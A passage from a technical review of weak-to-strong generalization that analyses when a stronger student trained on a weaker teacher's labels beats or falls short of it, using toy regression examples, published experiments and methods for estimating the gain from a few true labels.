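Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their cross-entropy guarantee on four language datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science exam questions), CosmosQA (everyday reasoning about a story) and Amazon Polarity (positive and negative product reviews). The teacher was GPT-2 with a linear head trained on the true labels for half of the data. It then labelled the other half for three larger students, GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL. Each student kept its pretrained network frozen and trained a mixture of 100 logistic heads, using the reversed KL loss and a penalty on large weights. In a parallel image experiment, AlexNet labelled CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures for two stronger networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8.

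Every student in the language experiments had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a larger gain. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. The theorem allows for this shortfall if the mixture has too few heads, but that can explain only part of it, because adding heads beyond a certain point made little difference.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju name misspecification as a major cause, noting that students trained on true labels still had a substantial test loss. That loss is weak evidence by itself, because even a perfect forecast has a positive cross-entropy if some questions are ambiguous or some labels are noisy, and a limited training set raises the loss further. The shortfall in the gain is more informative, because ambiguity adds the same amount to the teacher's and student's losses and so cancels when one is subtracted from the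 other.

They then scored the teacher and student against the predictions of the best student, the one trained on true labels, instead of against the true labels themselves. That best student belongs to the class, so the problem becomes realizable by construction. With this target, gain and misfit agreed more closely across the language and image datasets.

In the town example, this means replacing the target 2u + v with 2u. The student that learned 4u has a gain of 1 when measured against 2u, equal to its misfit, but a harm of 1 when measured against the true prices. So a match between gain and misfit after the switch is not evidence that the student is more accurate than its teacher.

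The check helps locate the shortfall. If training had failed to find the class member closest to the teacher's labels, the mismatch would probably have remained after the change of target. It shrank, so much of it must come from the difference between the best student and the truth. The check doesn't show what causes that difference, which could be a missing feature, too few true labels, or a weight penalty that acts like a smaller class.

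The students were also less accurate than those Burns and colleagues reported for the same language datasets. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suggest two reasons: they trained only the heads, while Burns and colleagues finetuned whole networks, and their reversed loss is harder to minimize. The first is a misspecification problem and the second is an optimization problem. However much each contributed, together they reduced the gain in these experiments but did not cause harm.

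### Eight teachers for one molecular student

Charikar and colleagues published numbers that can be compared more closely with their theorem. The task, Lipop, is to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs, with a linear head on its 768 frozen features. The teachers were 2-layer networks of different widths, each pretrained for only 2 epochs.

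If the problem were realizable, the student's error would be at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, and would equal that limit for a linear head with unlimited data. The table gives averages over three data splits, and its last column is the student's error minus this limit.

| Teacher's width | Teacher's error − misfit | Student's error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
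| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The student's error is above the limit in all eight rows. Some of the smaller excesses are within the variation between splits, and the rows are not independent tests because they share the same student and data. Still, an excess in every row suggests that at least one assumption of the realizable theorem failed.

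The excess is the misfit minus the gain, so the student does worse than its teacher only when the excess is larger than the misfit. In Charikar and colleagues' plots of these experiments, the gain followed the misfit fairly well.

Approximation error is one possible cause of the excess, and a limited number of weak labels is another. To see how they combine, write the trained student as s = Pg + d, where d is its sampling error. Since d lies inside the linear class, it adds ‖d‖² to the misfit. If it is unrelated to the transmitted error, it also adds ‖d‖² to the student's risk on average. The excess is then, on average,

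2⟨Qg, Qf⟩ + 2‖d‖²

The first term is the earlier correction for misspecification, which is positive when the teacher is partly right about what the student lacks. The second term is positive for any finite dataset, even in a realizable problem, and counts sampling error twice. For the widest teacher, a sampling error that raised the student's error by 0.087, or about 8%, would explain the entire excess. Noise in the laboratory measurements would not explain it, because such noise raises both the teacher's and the student's error equally.

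The two largest excesses occur with the teachers of width 96 and 48, and the smallest occur with the narrowest teachers. Misspecification would produce this pattern if wider teachers are more often right about the part the student is missing. But wider teachers may also produce more complicated labels, which would increase the sampling error.

Results on two other molecular datasets suggest that sampling error is important. The excess runs from 1.1 to 3.4 on ESOL (solubility in water) and from 0.1 to 6.5 on FreeSolv (the energy released when a molecule dissolves). Both datasets contain far fewer molecules than Lipop, but the student's head still has 768 weights to fit. On ESOL, the two narrowest teachers have the largest excesses. Such crude teachers are unlikely to capture much that MolBERT's features lack, so misspecification is a poor explanation for that pattern.

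Charikar and colleagues compiled these tables to test a rule for choosing between students: pick the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is lowest. The rule picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picked a student with an error of 5.0 when another had an error of 3.8. The rule works only if the excess is similar for every teacher, and on FreeSolv the excess differed between teachers.

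Repeating the Lipop experiment with many more weak labels would separate the two causes, because only the sampling term would shrink. A teacher can label any molecule, so these extra labels require no laboratory measurements.

### When the student has the worse representation

Misspecification is much easier to identify in the experiments where Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles. In one, the 8-layer network became the teacher and the 2-layer network became the student. In the other, the student's representation had five times as much added noise as the teacher's. The plots were mirror images of the original ones, with misfit now predicting a loss of about the same size.

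The exact formula predicts this reversal when the teacher's labels are nearly true, with harm close to A, the maximum for a closed convex class. Copied errors cannot explain the reversal, because the labels contain almost none. Poor optimization is also an unlikely explanation, because the same training procedure produced gains before the swap.

In their experiment with scarce pretraining data, Charikar and colleagues kept the original roles and still trained each student head on 2,000 weak labels. Only the representations changed, so they must have caused the harm to the 8-layer student. The 8-layer architecture could presumably have expressed a better representation, so the original cause was a lack of pretraining data. But once the network is frozen, a linear head cannot make up for what pretraining failed to learn, so the harm at that stage is due to misspecification.

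In all three experiments, the teacher's risk is below A, so harm is certain. None of them tests the more worrying case of a student that would beat its teacher if both had true labels but does worse when it learns from the teacher.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Their students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. The teachers were the 1-billion-parameter models from the same two families. The task was to predict which of two replies people or an AI judge would prefer, using one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The researchers trained a linear head on each student's frozen network for one pass through the weak labels.

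Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints were among the students that failed to beat their teacher. Student accuracy then rose and eventually levelled off, with fluctuations between checkpoints. To see how much this pattern depended on the representation, Yao and colleagues also trained a *linear probe* on each checkpoint, a linear classifier that predicts a concept from the model's internal features. Probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in student performance for Pythia on the harmlessness data (R² ≈ 0.90). It was a better predictor than the checkpoint's pretraining loss.

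In their mathematical model, early failure comes from optimization, but this explanation fits the language-model experiment less well. Fitting a linear head with a standard loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck because of a bad starting point, although a single pass may leave the head undertrained. Missing or poorly organized features are a more likely cause of the early failures. The correlation with probe accuracy supports this, but part of that correlation is expected anyway because the probe and the student both apply a linear classifier to the same features.

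By the later plateau, the student's features are good enough to beat the teacher, and Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to noise in the weak labels. If they are right, misspecification is the main obstacle early in pretraining, and imitation of the teacher's errors becomes the main obstacle later.

### Questions that only the teacher answers correctly

In ordinary benchmarks, nobody knows which part of the target a language model cannot express. A rough substitute is to look for questions that the teacher answers correctly but a student trained on true labels gets wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) collected such questions in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They trained 12 teacher-student pairs on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion.

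On average, the students were right 75.1% of the time before training and the teachers 79.2%. After training on weak labels the students reached 82.5%, while students trained on true labels, the ceiling models, reached 86.3%. For 89.2% of questions, either the teacher or the ceiling was right. Together these averages imply the following division of the test questions:

| | Ceiling right | Ceiling wrong |
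|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 76.3% | 2.9% |
| Teacher wrong | 10.0% | 10.8% |

Goel and colleagues report that the weakly trained student was right on 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling answered correctly and 42.2% of those that only the teacher answered correctly. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives a rough breakdown of the gain. The student gained about 7.2 percentage points by correcting the teacher where the ceiling was right, and lost about 1.7 by abandoning the teacher's correct answers where the ceiling was wrong. It lost about 2.2 more on the remaining questions, for a net gain of 3.3.

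The two main amounts resemble the two sides of the squared-loss formula, where the student gains by dropping the teacher's errors and loses by dropping what the teacher gets right. But a ceiling model's mistake does not prove that no model in the student class could answer the question correctly. The ceiling model was trained on a limited set of labels, and a second training run might have produced different mistakes. The weakly trained students answered 42.2% of the questions the ceiling model got wrong correctly, so not all of those questions are beyond the class.

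Goel and colleagues interpret the 42.2% as knowledge passed on by the teacher. Some of it probably is, but these tasks have only two answers, so chance differences between training runs would also make the student right on some questions. The accuracy of a second ceiling model on the same questions would provide a baseline.

Even if misspecification caused all the ceiling's mistakes in that cell, the student could lose at most 2.9 points, while it could gain up to 10.0 points by avoiding the teacher's correctable mistakes. On familiar benchmarks, then, the student's possible gain is larger than its possible loss. That average covers 180 training runs, so misspecification could still have caused harm in individual runs. The result could also be different on tasks that pretraining covered less well.

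Goel and colleagues also tested whether differences between teacher and student predict success. Their similarity measure, CAPA, uses two models' answer probabilities to measure how much they agree beyond what their accuracies alone would predict. Students that were less similar to their teachers before training improved more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so the gap accounts for much of the original relationship.

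Their accuracy figures measure improvement from the student's own starting point. A student that rises from 60% to 75% under an 80% teacher has improved by 15 points but is still less accurate than the teacher. Neither low similarity between the two models nor a large misfit shows which one is right.

Similarity also matters for imitation, because a student is unlikely to correct a mistake it would have made anyway. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two difficult benchmarks and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. They compared models of roughly equal accuracy, so the trend may not hold between a weak teacher and a much stronger student. If it does hold, future students will copy more of their teachers' errors.

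### Different groups in the teacher's and student's data

A student can also lose its advantage over its teacher when the two train on different mixes of inputs. Liu, Dong and Lei studied this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), using image datasets in which a label usually appears with a particular background or attribute. In Waterbirds, for example, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The exceptions form the *minority group*, which makes up 5% of the original training set.

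The experiments drew teachers and students from five pretrained vision networks, all kept frozen, and trained only the classification heads. They varied the minority's share separately in the teacher's data and the student's data, and tested on balanced data. With a teacher trained on balanced data, the gain grew as the student's data became more balanced. With a teacher trained on the original, unbalanced data, the gain was positive when the student's data had the same imbalance, but fell as the student's data became more balanced. The second result is surprising because balanced data normally help a classifier avoid relying on backgrounds.

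Their regression theory explains it without misspecification. The target depends only on core features, such as the bird's shape, which both models have. Each model also has features that let it treat the groups differently. All of the teacher's error comes from noise in its limited set of true labels.

In a simple case, the teacher has one group feature, the student's group features have nothing in common with it, and weak labels are unlimited. Let a, b and c be the minority's share in the teacher's data, the student's data and the test data, and let R measure how far apart the groups are on the teacher's group feature. In suitable units, the formulas of Liu and colleagues become

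teacher's risk = 2 + (c − a)²R

student's risk = 1 + (b − a)²R

The student's risk depends on b − a because a regression is most precise near the average of its training data. The student cannot represent the part of the teacher's error that varies with the teacher's group feature, so it copies the teacher's average behaviour at its own mix of groups. The further that mix is from the one the teacher trained on, the noisier the behaviour it copies. With a = 0.4, a balanced test set and R = 20, the results are:

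| Minority share in student's data | Teacher's risk | Student's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

The harm in the last row occurs in a realizable problem with unlimited weak labels. It has the same cause as in the earlier example, where the student trained in one town and worked in another. When the student's data match the test data, as in the middle row, the original guarantee applies, so the gain cannot be negative. In this example, the gain is then 1 however unbalanced the teacher's data are.

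The image experiments follow the pattern in the theory, so a mismatch in inputs combined with imitation is the best explanation for the shrinking gains. Misspecification may also have contributed, because real vision features need not satisfy the theory's assumption of zero approximation error. A second experiment suggests that misspecification was not the main limit on the gains. Liu and colleagues retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the average relative improvement was 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. The frozen features and the teacher that supplied the labels were the same, so the student's model class must have contained better classifiers than the ones ordinary training had found.

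### Bias, variance and the choice of loss

In that theory, the teacher's error is entirely *variance*, meaning that it would average out over many teachers trained on different samples. This may not hold for language models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* measured both variance and *bias*, the error that remains in the average student, on Amazon Polarity. GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, all with full finetuning. For each pair, several copies of the teacher were trained on separate portions of the data so that the students' cross-entropy could be split into bias and variance.

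Bias was much larger than variance in both model families, and larger students did better mainly because they had less bias. Averaging the teachers' predictions also lowered the loss, but mostly by reducing variance.

High bias might seem to indicate misspecification, but it has two sources. For squared loss and a linear class with unlimited weak labels, the bias is

A + ‖Pē‖²

where ē is the average error of all the teachers. The second part is error that the teachers share and the student copies. Copies of the same pretrained model are likely to share many mistakes, so the experiment could show a large bias even if A were zero. With cross-entropy and one recorded answer per question, ambiguous questions add to the bias as well. Measuring the bias of students trained on true labels would help to separate these sources, because it would remove the shared teacher error and leave the rest.

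The same paper contains a clearer case of a training problem. On a helpfulness dataset, Qwen-1.8B taught Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B with standard cross-entropy. Qwen-14B reached 66.0% accuracy, lower than Qwen-7B's 68.5%. When the loss was switched to reverse cross-entropy for the teacher's low-confidence labels, both students reached 69.2%. The larger model could therefore represent a better answer than standard training found, so its lower initial accuracy was not a sign of misspecification.

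Comparisons between training methods can identify problems of this kind, but many of them use PGR, which measures misspecification poorly. The ceiling in PGR has the same architecture and pretraining as the student, so anything missing from the model class lowers both the ceiling's score and the student's. In the earlier town example with a teacher of 2u + 1.5v, PGR calculated from the risks is 100%, even though the student's risk is four times the teacher's.

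This limits what we can conclude from the recent work by Wen and colleagues. Their AI agents reached near-perfect PGR on a chat-preference task, which showed that earlier training methods had missed most of the available gain, but not how close the ceiling was to the truth. On coding, one of the agents' methods worsened performance and another improved it, so the training method is a more likely cause of that harm than a gap in the student's class.

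## Can harm be detected and avoided with few true labels?

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to tell whether a misspecified student does better or worse than its weak teacher. A developer can often find out from a small random sample of true labels, because only one term in the student's gain over the teacher depends on them.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai prove the first point with two problems that can't be told apart without true labels. Let u, z and v again be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The teacher is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The target is ½u + v in one problem and its negative in the other.

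| | Target ½u + v | Target −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Approximation error A | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's risk | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

The teacher's weight on v is correct in the first world and has the wrong sign in the second. The inputs, the weak labels and the student are the same in both worlds, and so is everything a developer could compute from them, including the results of training more students. Any rule for guessing the sign of the gain based on this information therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

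A second teacher does not solve the problem. The difference between two teachers' predictions equals the difference between their errors, so comparing their predictions cannot reveal an error they share.

Knowing how the teacher learned narrows the possibilities, but not always enough to tell whether the student gained. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the teacher is the best fit to the true labels that uses u alone, and the student can learn only multiples of u − v + 2z. The student gains 1/6 if the target is u + v + 2z but loses 5/2 if it is u + v − 2z. In both cases the teacher is u, its risk is 5 and A is 10/3, so a developer who knew the teacher's training rule, its exact risk and A would still not know whether the student had gained.

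### The one term that needs true labels

To find what is missing, expand the two risks:

‖g − f‖² = ‖g‖² − 2⟨f, g⟩ + ‖f‖²

‖s − f‖² = ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, s⟩ + ‖f‖²

Subtracting the second from the first cancels ‖f‖² and leaves

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

The first two terms are average squared predictions, which we can estimate to any precision from unlabelled inputs. Only the last term involves the target. In both worlds, ‖g‖² is 6, ‖s‖² is 5 and g − s is v, so the gain is 1 − 2⟨f, v⟩. The average ⟨f, v⟩ is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the gains are −1 and 3.

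This identity requires neither convexity nor exact minimization, so for squared loss it also holds when the developer finetunes the student's whole network. For cross-entropy or accuracy, the developer can score both models on the same true labels and average the difference.

The developer can estimate the last term by drawing n inputs at random, obtaining a true label y for each, and averaging y × (g − s). The labels may be noisy as long as they are right on average at each input. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and the average over 100 labels is 0.9. The estimated gain is then 6 − 5 − 1.8 = −0.8. Its standard error is 0.22, so a 95% interval is about −1.2 to −0.4, and the developer can conclude that the student is worse than its teacher.

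A simpler method compares the two models' squared errors on the labelled sample. The noise variance cancels here too, but in this example the standard error with 100 labels would be 0.41 in the first world and 0.57 in the second. Random correlations among u, z and v in the small sample affect the terms that unlabelled data had determined.

The simpler method, comparing squared errors, can be better when both models are accurate. Li and Cai's general estimator subtracts a reference prediction from each label before averaging, then adds back the gain that the reference implies. The closer the reference is to the truth, the less the estimate varies. Comparing squared errors amounts to using the midpoint between teacher and student as the reference, whereas the calculation above used zero. In this example the midpoint is further from the truth than zero, but for two good models it would usually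 be much closer.

### How many true labels

If one label contributes a variance of V, the estimate from n labels has a standard error of √(V/n). Getting the sign right 95% of the time then takes about

n = 2.7 × V / gain²

To see the effect of the gain's size, let the target be ½u + bv. The gain is then 1 − 2b, and V is 1 plus four times the noise variance for every b.

| Target's weight on v | Gain | Labels needed, noise variance 1 | Labels needed, noise variance 4 |
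|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 14 | 46 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 55 | 184 |
| 0.55 | −0.1 | 1,353 | 4,600 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of labels needed. Li and Cai prove upper and lower bounds with this dependence on the noise and the gain, so in the worst case, using the labels more cleverly could improve only the constant factor.

Small gains take many labels to classify, but mistakes about them matter less, because choosing wrongly between teacher and student makes the result worse by exactly the size of the gain. In this example, with 100 labels and a noise variance of 1, the developer would have less than a 5% chance of misjudging any gain larger than about 0.37.

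A developer with several teachers may want to know whether each one's gain is positive or negative. The number of labels needed depends on how much the function g − s, the difference between a teacher and its student, varies from teacher to teacher. In Li and Cai's simulations, getting every sign right 90% of the time took 100 to 110 labels for 2 to 256 teachers when these differences were identical. When they were unrelated, it took 175 labels for 2 teachers and 749 for 256.

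Choosing a student with the same labels that measure its gain tends to overstate that gain. If 32 students all have a true gain of zero, the one with the highest estimate will often look like a clear success. Li and Cai find that an ordinary confidence interval for the chosen student contains the true gain too rarely, and that a wider interval accounting for all the candidates, or a fresh set of labels, corrects this. For the same reason, labels used to train either model shouldn't be used to measure the gain.

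The estimate also depends on the quality and coverage of the true labels. If annotators have a systematic bias b(x), the estimated gain shifts by −2⟨b, g − s⟩. In the second world, annotators who shared the teacher's belief about v might report −½u + v when the truth is −½u − v. The estimate would then converge to −1, although the student's actual gain is 3. More labels from these annotators would make the wrong estimate look more certain. This is a serious limitation when people supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check.

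Coverage is a problem when the two models rarely differ. If they disagree on 1% of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of those inputs. Inputs where g equals s contribute nothing to the gain, so a developer can find the inputs where they differ, which requires no labels, then label a sample of only those and multiply the average gain by their share of all inputs. The same identity justifies this shortcut, but Li and Cai's guarantees cover only labels for inputs drawn at random from all inputs.

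### What an outside bound can settle

A developer with no true labels may still have grounds to believe that the student can represent most of the target. Suppose the student class is linear and the part of the target outside it has a root-mean-square size of at most ρ, so that A is at most ρ². Li and Cai show that the possible gains are then exactly those between

M − 2ρ√M and M + 2ρ√M

The lower end is positive when the misfit M is more than 4ρ², which is the earlier condition M > 4A with the bound ρ² in place of A. In both worlds, M and ρ are 1, so the interval runs from −1 to 3, with one world at each end. If the developer could justify a ρ of 0.4, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8, which would guarantee a gain.

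The developer can also centre the bound on a guess. If they believe that the part the student cannot express is 0.9v, to within 0.3, the interval becomes −1.4 to −0.2, and harm is certain provided the belief is correct. Li and Cai stress that ρ is an assumption from outside the data, and that agreement among teachers cannot confirm it.

A value for ρ could come from a similar task that has true labels, or from a student trained on a few true labels for the task itself. No member of the class has a risk below A, so that student's squared error on fresh true labels is an upper bound on A, apart from sampling error. In the two worlds, noise with a variance of 1 would raise this bound to at least 2, and the interval would include both gains and losses. The same labels would be more useful in the direct estimate.

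### Tests for misspecification

A test that finds the class misspecified does not show that the student was harmed. A is 1 in both worlds, so even a perfect test would give the same result for a loss of 1 and a gain of 3. Tests are more useful for finding out why a student falls short, and therefore what might help.

The most informative one compares the student's residuals (labels minus predictions) on true labels with its residuals on the teacher's labels. Comparing only their sizes would not separate missing features from copied errors or noise. The average product of the two residuals is better, because the identity behind the original guarantee can be written as

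gain = M − 2⟨f − s, g − s⟩

The student is worse than its teacher exactly when this product exceeds half the misfit, which is ½ in both worlds. The product is 1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so the student is worse only in the first.

The assumptions behind the original guarantee rule out a positive product, so a clearly positive value means that at least one of them failed. A value near zero means that the gain is close to the misfit, but it doesn't prove realizability.

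White's specification test compares the matrices H and J from the sandwich formula, which should agree if the likelihood model is correct. The developer fits the student to true labels and checks whether H and J differ by more than chance would explain. For the coefficients in a least-squares fit, this amounts to checking whether the squared residuals vary with the squares and products of the student's features.

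That check can be wrong in both directions. In the first world, a student trained on true labels learns ½u and leaves a residual of v plus noise. Since v² is always 1, the squared residuals do not vary with u or z, and the coefficients pass the test even though A is 1. A student with the right predictions, however, would fail the test if the labels were noisier for some inputs than for others. The test is also hard to use on large representations. MolBERT's 768 features have 295,296 distinct squares and products, far too many to check one by one with a small set of true labels.

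Refitting under different input weights is a more relevant test because it concerns predictions rather than noise. Buja and colleagues' results imply that a linear class containing the true function has the same best fit under any weighting that keeps its features distinguishable. If the developer reweights the true-labelled examples and a coefficient changes by more than sampling error, that is therefore evidence of misspecification.

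What this test can detect depends on the weights. Weights based only on u and z leave the coefficient on u at ½ in the first world, because v remains unrelated to both. If the developer instead gives a weight of 1.8 to examples where u and v agree and 0.2 to the rest, the coefficient on u rises to 1.3, but 100 labels then give only about as much precision as 61 equally weighted labels. The developer would also have to suspect that v matters before building the weights.

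### Comparing the remedies

A linear student's risk is A plus the transmitted error ‖Pe‖². Each remedy changes a different part of this sum or replaces the student. The table applies each remedy to the two worlds, assuming unlimited data.

| Remedy | Risk if f = ½u + v | Risk if f = −½u − v | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student) | 4.25 | 8.25 | |
| Keep the teacher | 3.25 | 11.25 | Replaces the student |
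| Add v to the representation | 3.25 | 11.25 | A and transmitted error |
| Mixture of linear heads | 4.25 | 8.25 | Nothing here |
| Average with a second teacher, −2u + z − v | 2.25 | 2.25 | Transmitted error |
| Reweight inputs | 4.25 | 8.25 | Nothing here |
| Fit the student's residual on true labels | 1 | 1 | Transmitted error |

**Keeping the teacher** removes the harm by definition, and the direct estimate of the gain shows when to do it. But keeping the teacher also gives up any gain, which would be 3 in the second world. The teacher must be available whenever someone uses the system, which may be impractical if the teacher is a person.

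The developer can also blend the two models as s + b(g − s). The best b is the average product of residuals from the previous test, divided by the misfit. The blend's risk is 3.25 in the first world and 7.25 in the second, where it is better than either model alone. Only b has to be estimated, and with 100 true labels and a noise variance of 1, this adds only about 0.01 to the risk.

**A richer representation** lowers A, but it also lets the student copy more of the teacher's mistakes. By Li and Cai's exact formula, adding one uncorrelated feature changes the student's risk by

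(teacher's error in that feature's weight)² − (target's weight)²

when the feature has a mean square of 1. For v, this is −1 in the first world and +3 in the second. The feature helps only if the teacher's weight on it is between zero and twice the correct one. Charikar and colleagues point out that the √A term in their Theorem 2 vanishes as the representation improves, but the misfit can shrink too, and the guaranteed gain with it. The experiments by Yao and colleagues support the remedy for weakly pretrained models, whose students began to beat their teachers only after more pretraining. The cost is that extra pretraining, or finetuning more of the network, which may make the class non-convex.

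**A mixture of heads** addresses the non-convexity of logistic heads but is harder to optimize. Under squared loss, an average of linear heads is another linear head, so a mixture adds nothing. With cross-entropy, a mixture can express more functions than one head, but it cannot recover information missing from the features. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem for mixtures assumes realizability, and in their tests on real models the gain still fell short of the misfit.

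**Averaging several teachers** reduces the errors that differ between them. In the two worlds, the second teacher's error on u largely cancels the first's, and the student does better than either teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* suggests averaging as a substitute for the posterior mean teacher, which developers generally cannot compute, and notes that this is consistent with other researchers' earlier experiments. Averaging requires training or hiring several teachers whose mistakes differ.

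Averaging the teachers' labels fails when the teachers share an error that the student can express. Li and Cai give two teachers with errors u + v and u − v, where the student can express u but not v. Suppose A is 0.5. Each teacher has a risk of 2 and produces a student with a risk of 1.5, a gain of 0.5. Averaging cancels v, which halves the labels' risk to 1 but doesn't help the student, because the student already ignored v. The shared error u remains, so the student's risk stays at 1.5, which is 0.5 worse than its labels.

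Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for ways to combine teachers so that the gain is close to the sum of the teachers' misfits. A weighted average cannot achieve this for a linear student if the gain is measured against the averaged labels, because Li and Cai's result on mixed teachers implies that this gain never exceeds the largest gain from a single teacher.

True labels can help to choose the weights, but this requires different information from determining the sign of the gain. For a linear student, the best weights depend on the part of the target inside the class, while the gain depends on the part outside it. In the two worlds, the best weights on the first and second teachers are 5/8 and 3/8 if the target is ½u + v, and 3/8 and 5/8 if the target is −(½u + v). Each pair of weights gives a risk of 2 in the world where it is best. Without true labels, every rule has an expected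 excess risk of at least 0.25 in at least one world, and equal weights have an excess of 0.25 in both. With 100 true labels and a noise variance of 1, the expected excess falls to about 0.02.

**Reweighting inputs** corrects only a mismatch between training inputs and those in use, as in the two-town example, and makes the fit less precise. The two worlds have no such mismatch, so reweighting has no effect there. The theory behind it comes from ordinary regression and fails for inputs that never occur in training.

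**Fitting the student's residual on true labels** means training a second linear head to predict y − s and adding its output to the student's. In the first world, the second head learns −1.5u − z, so the corrected student is ½u, with risk A. This removes all the transmitted error, but no correction from the same features can reduce A.

With limited labels, the correction brings its own error. For d Gaussian features and n labels, ordinary least squares adds an average risk of

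(A + noise variance) × d / (n − d − 1)

if the missing part of the target is independent of the features. With 100 labels, 2 features and a noise variance of 1, this is about 0.04, and the corrected student's risk is 1.04. With 70 features, most of them irrelevant, it is about 4.8. The total of 5.8 is then worse than the uncorrected student's 4.25. A penalty on the correction's weights would reduce this error but also leave some of the teacher's mistakes in place. Li and Cai name this combination of weak and true labels as one that they do not analyse, so its use for weak-to-strong training remains a suggestion.

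In the two-feature example, least squares on the true labels alone gives the same corrected student, so weak labels are not needed. Weak labels become useful when true labels are scarce compared with the number of features. Suppose the student has 768 equally important features, the target could point in any direction among them, and there are 100 true labels. Li and Cai prove that any method using only those labels leaves at least 87% of the target's mean square unexplained on average. Weighting two teachers still means choosing only one number, but this helps only if some mixture of their students is already close to the target.
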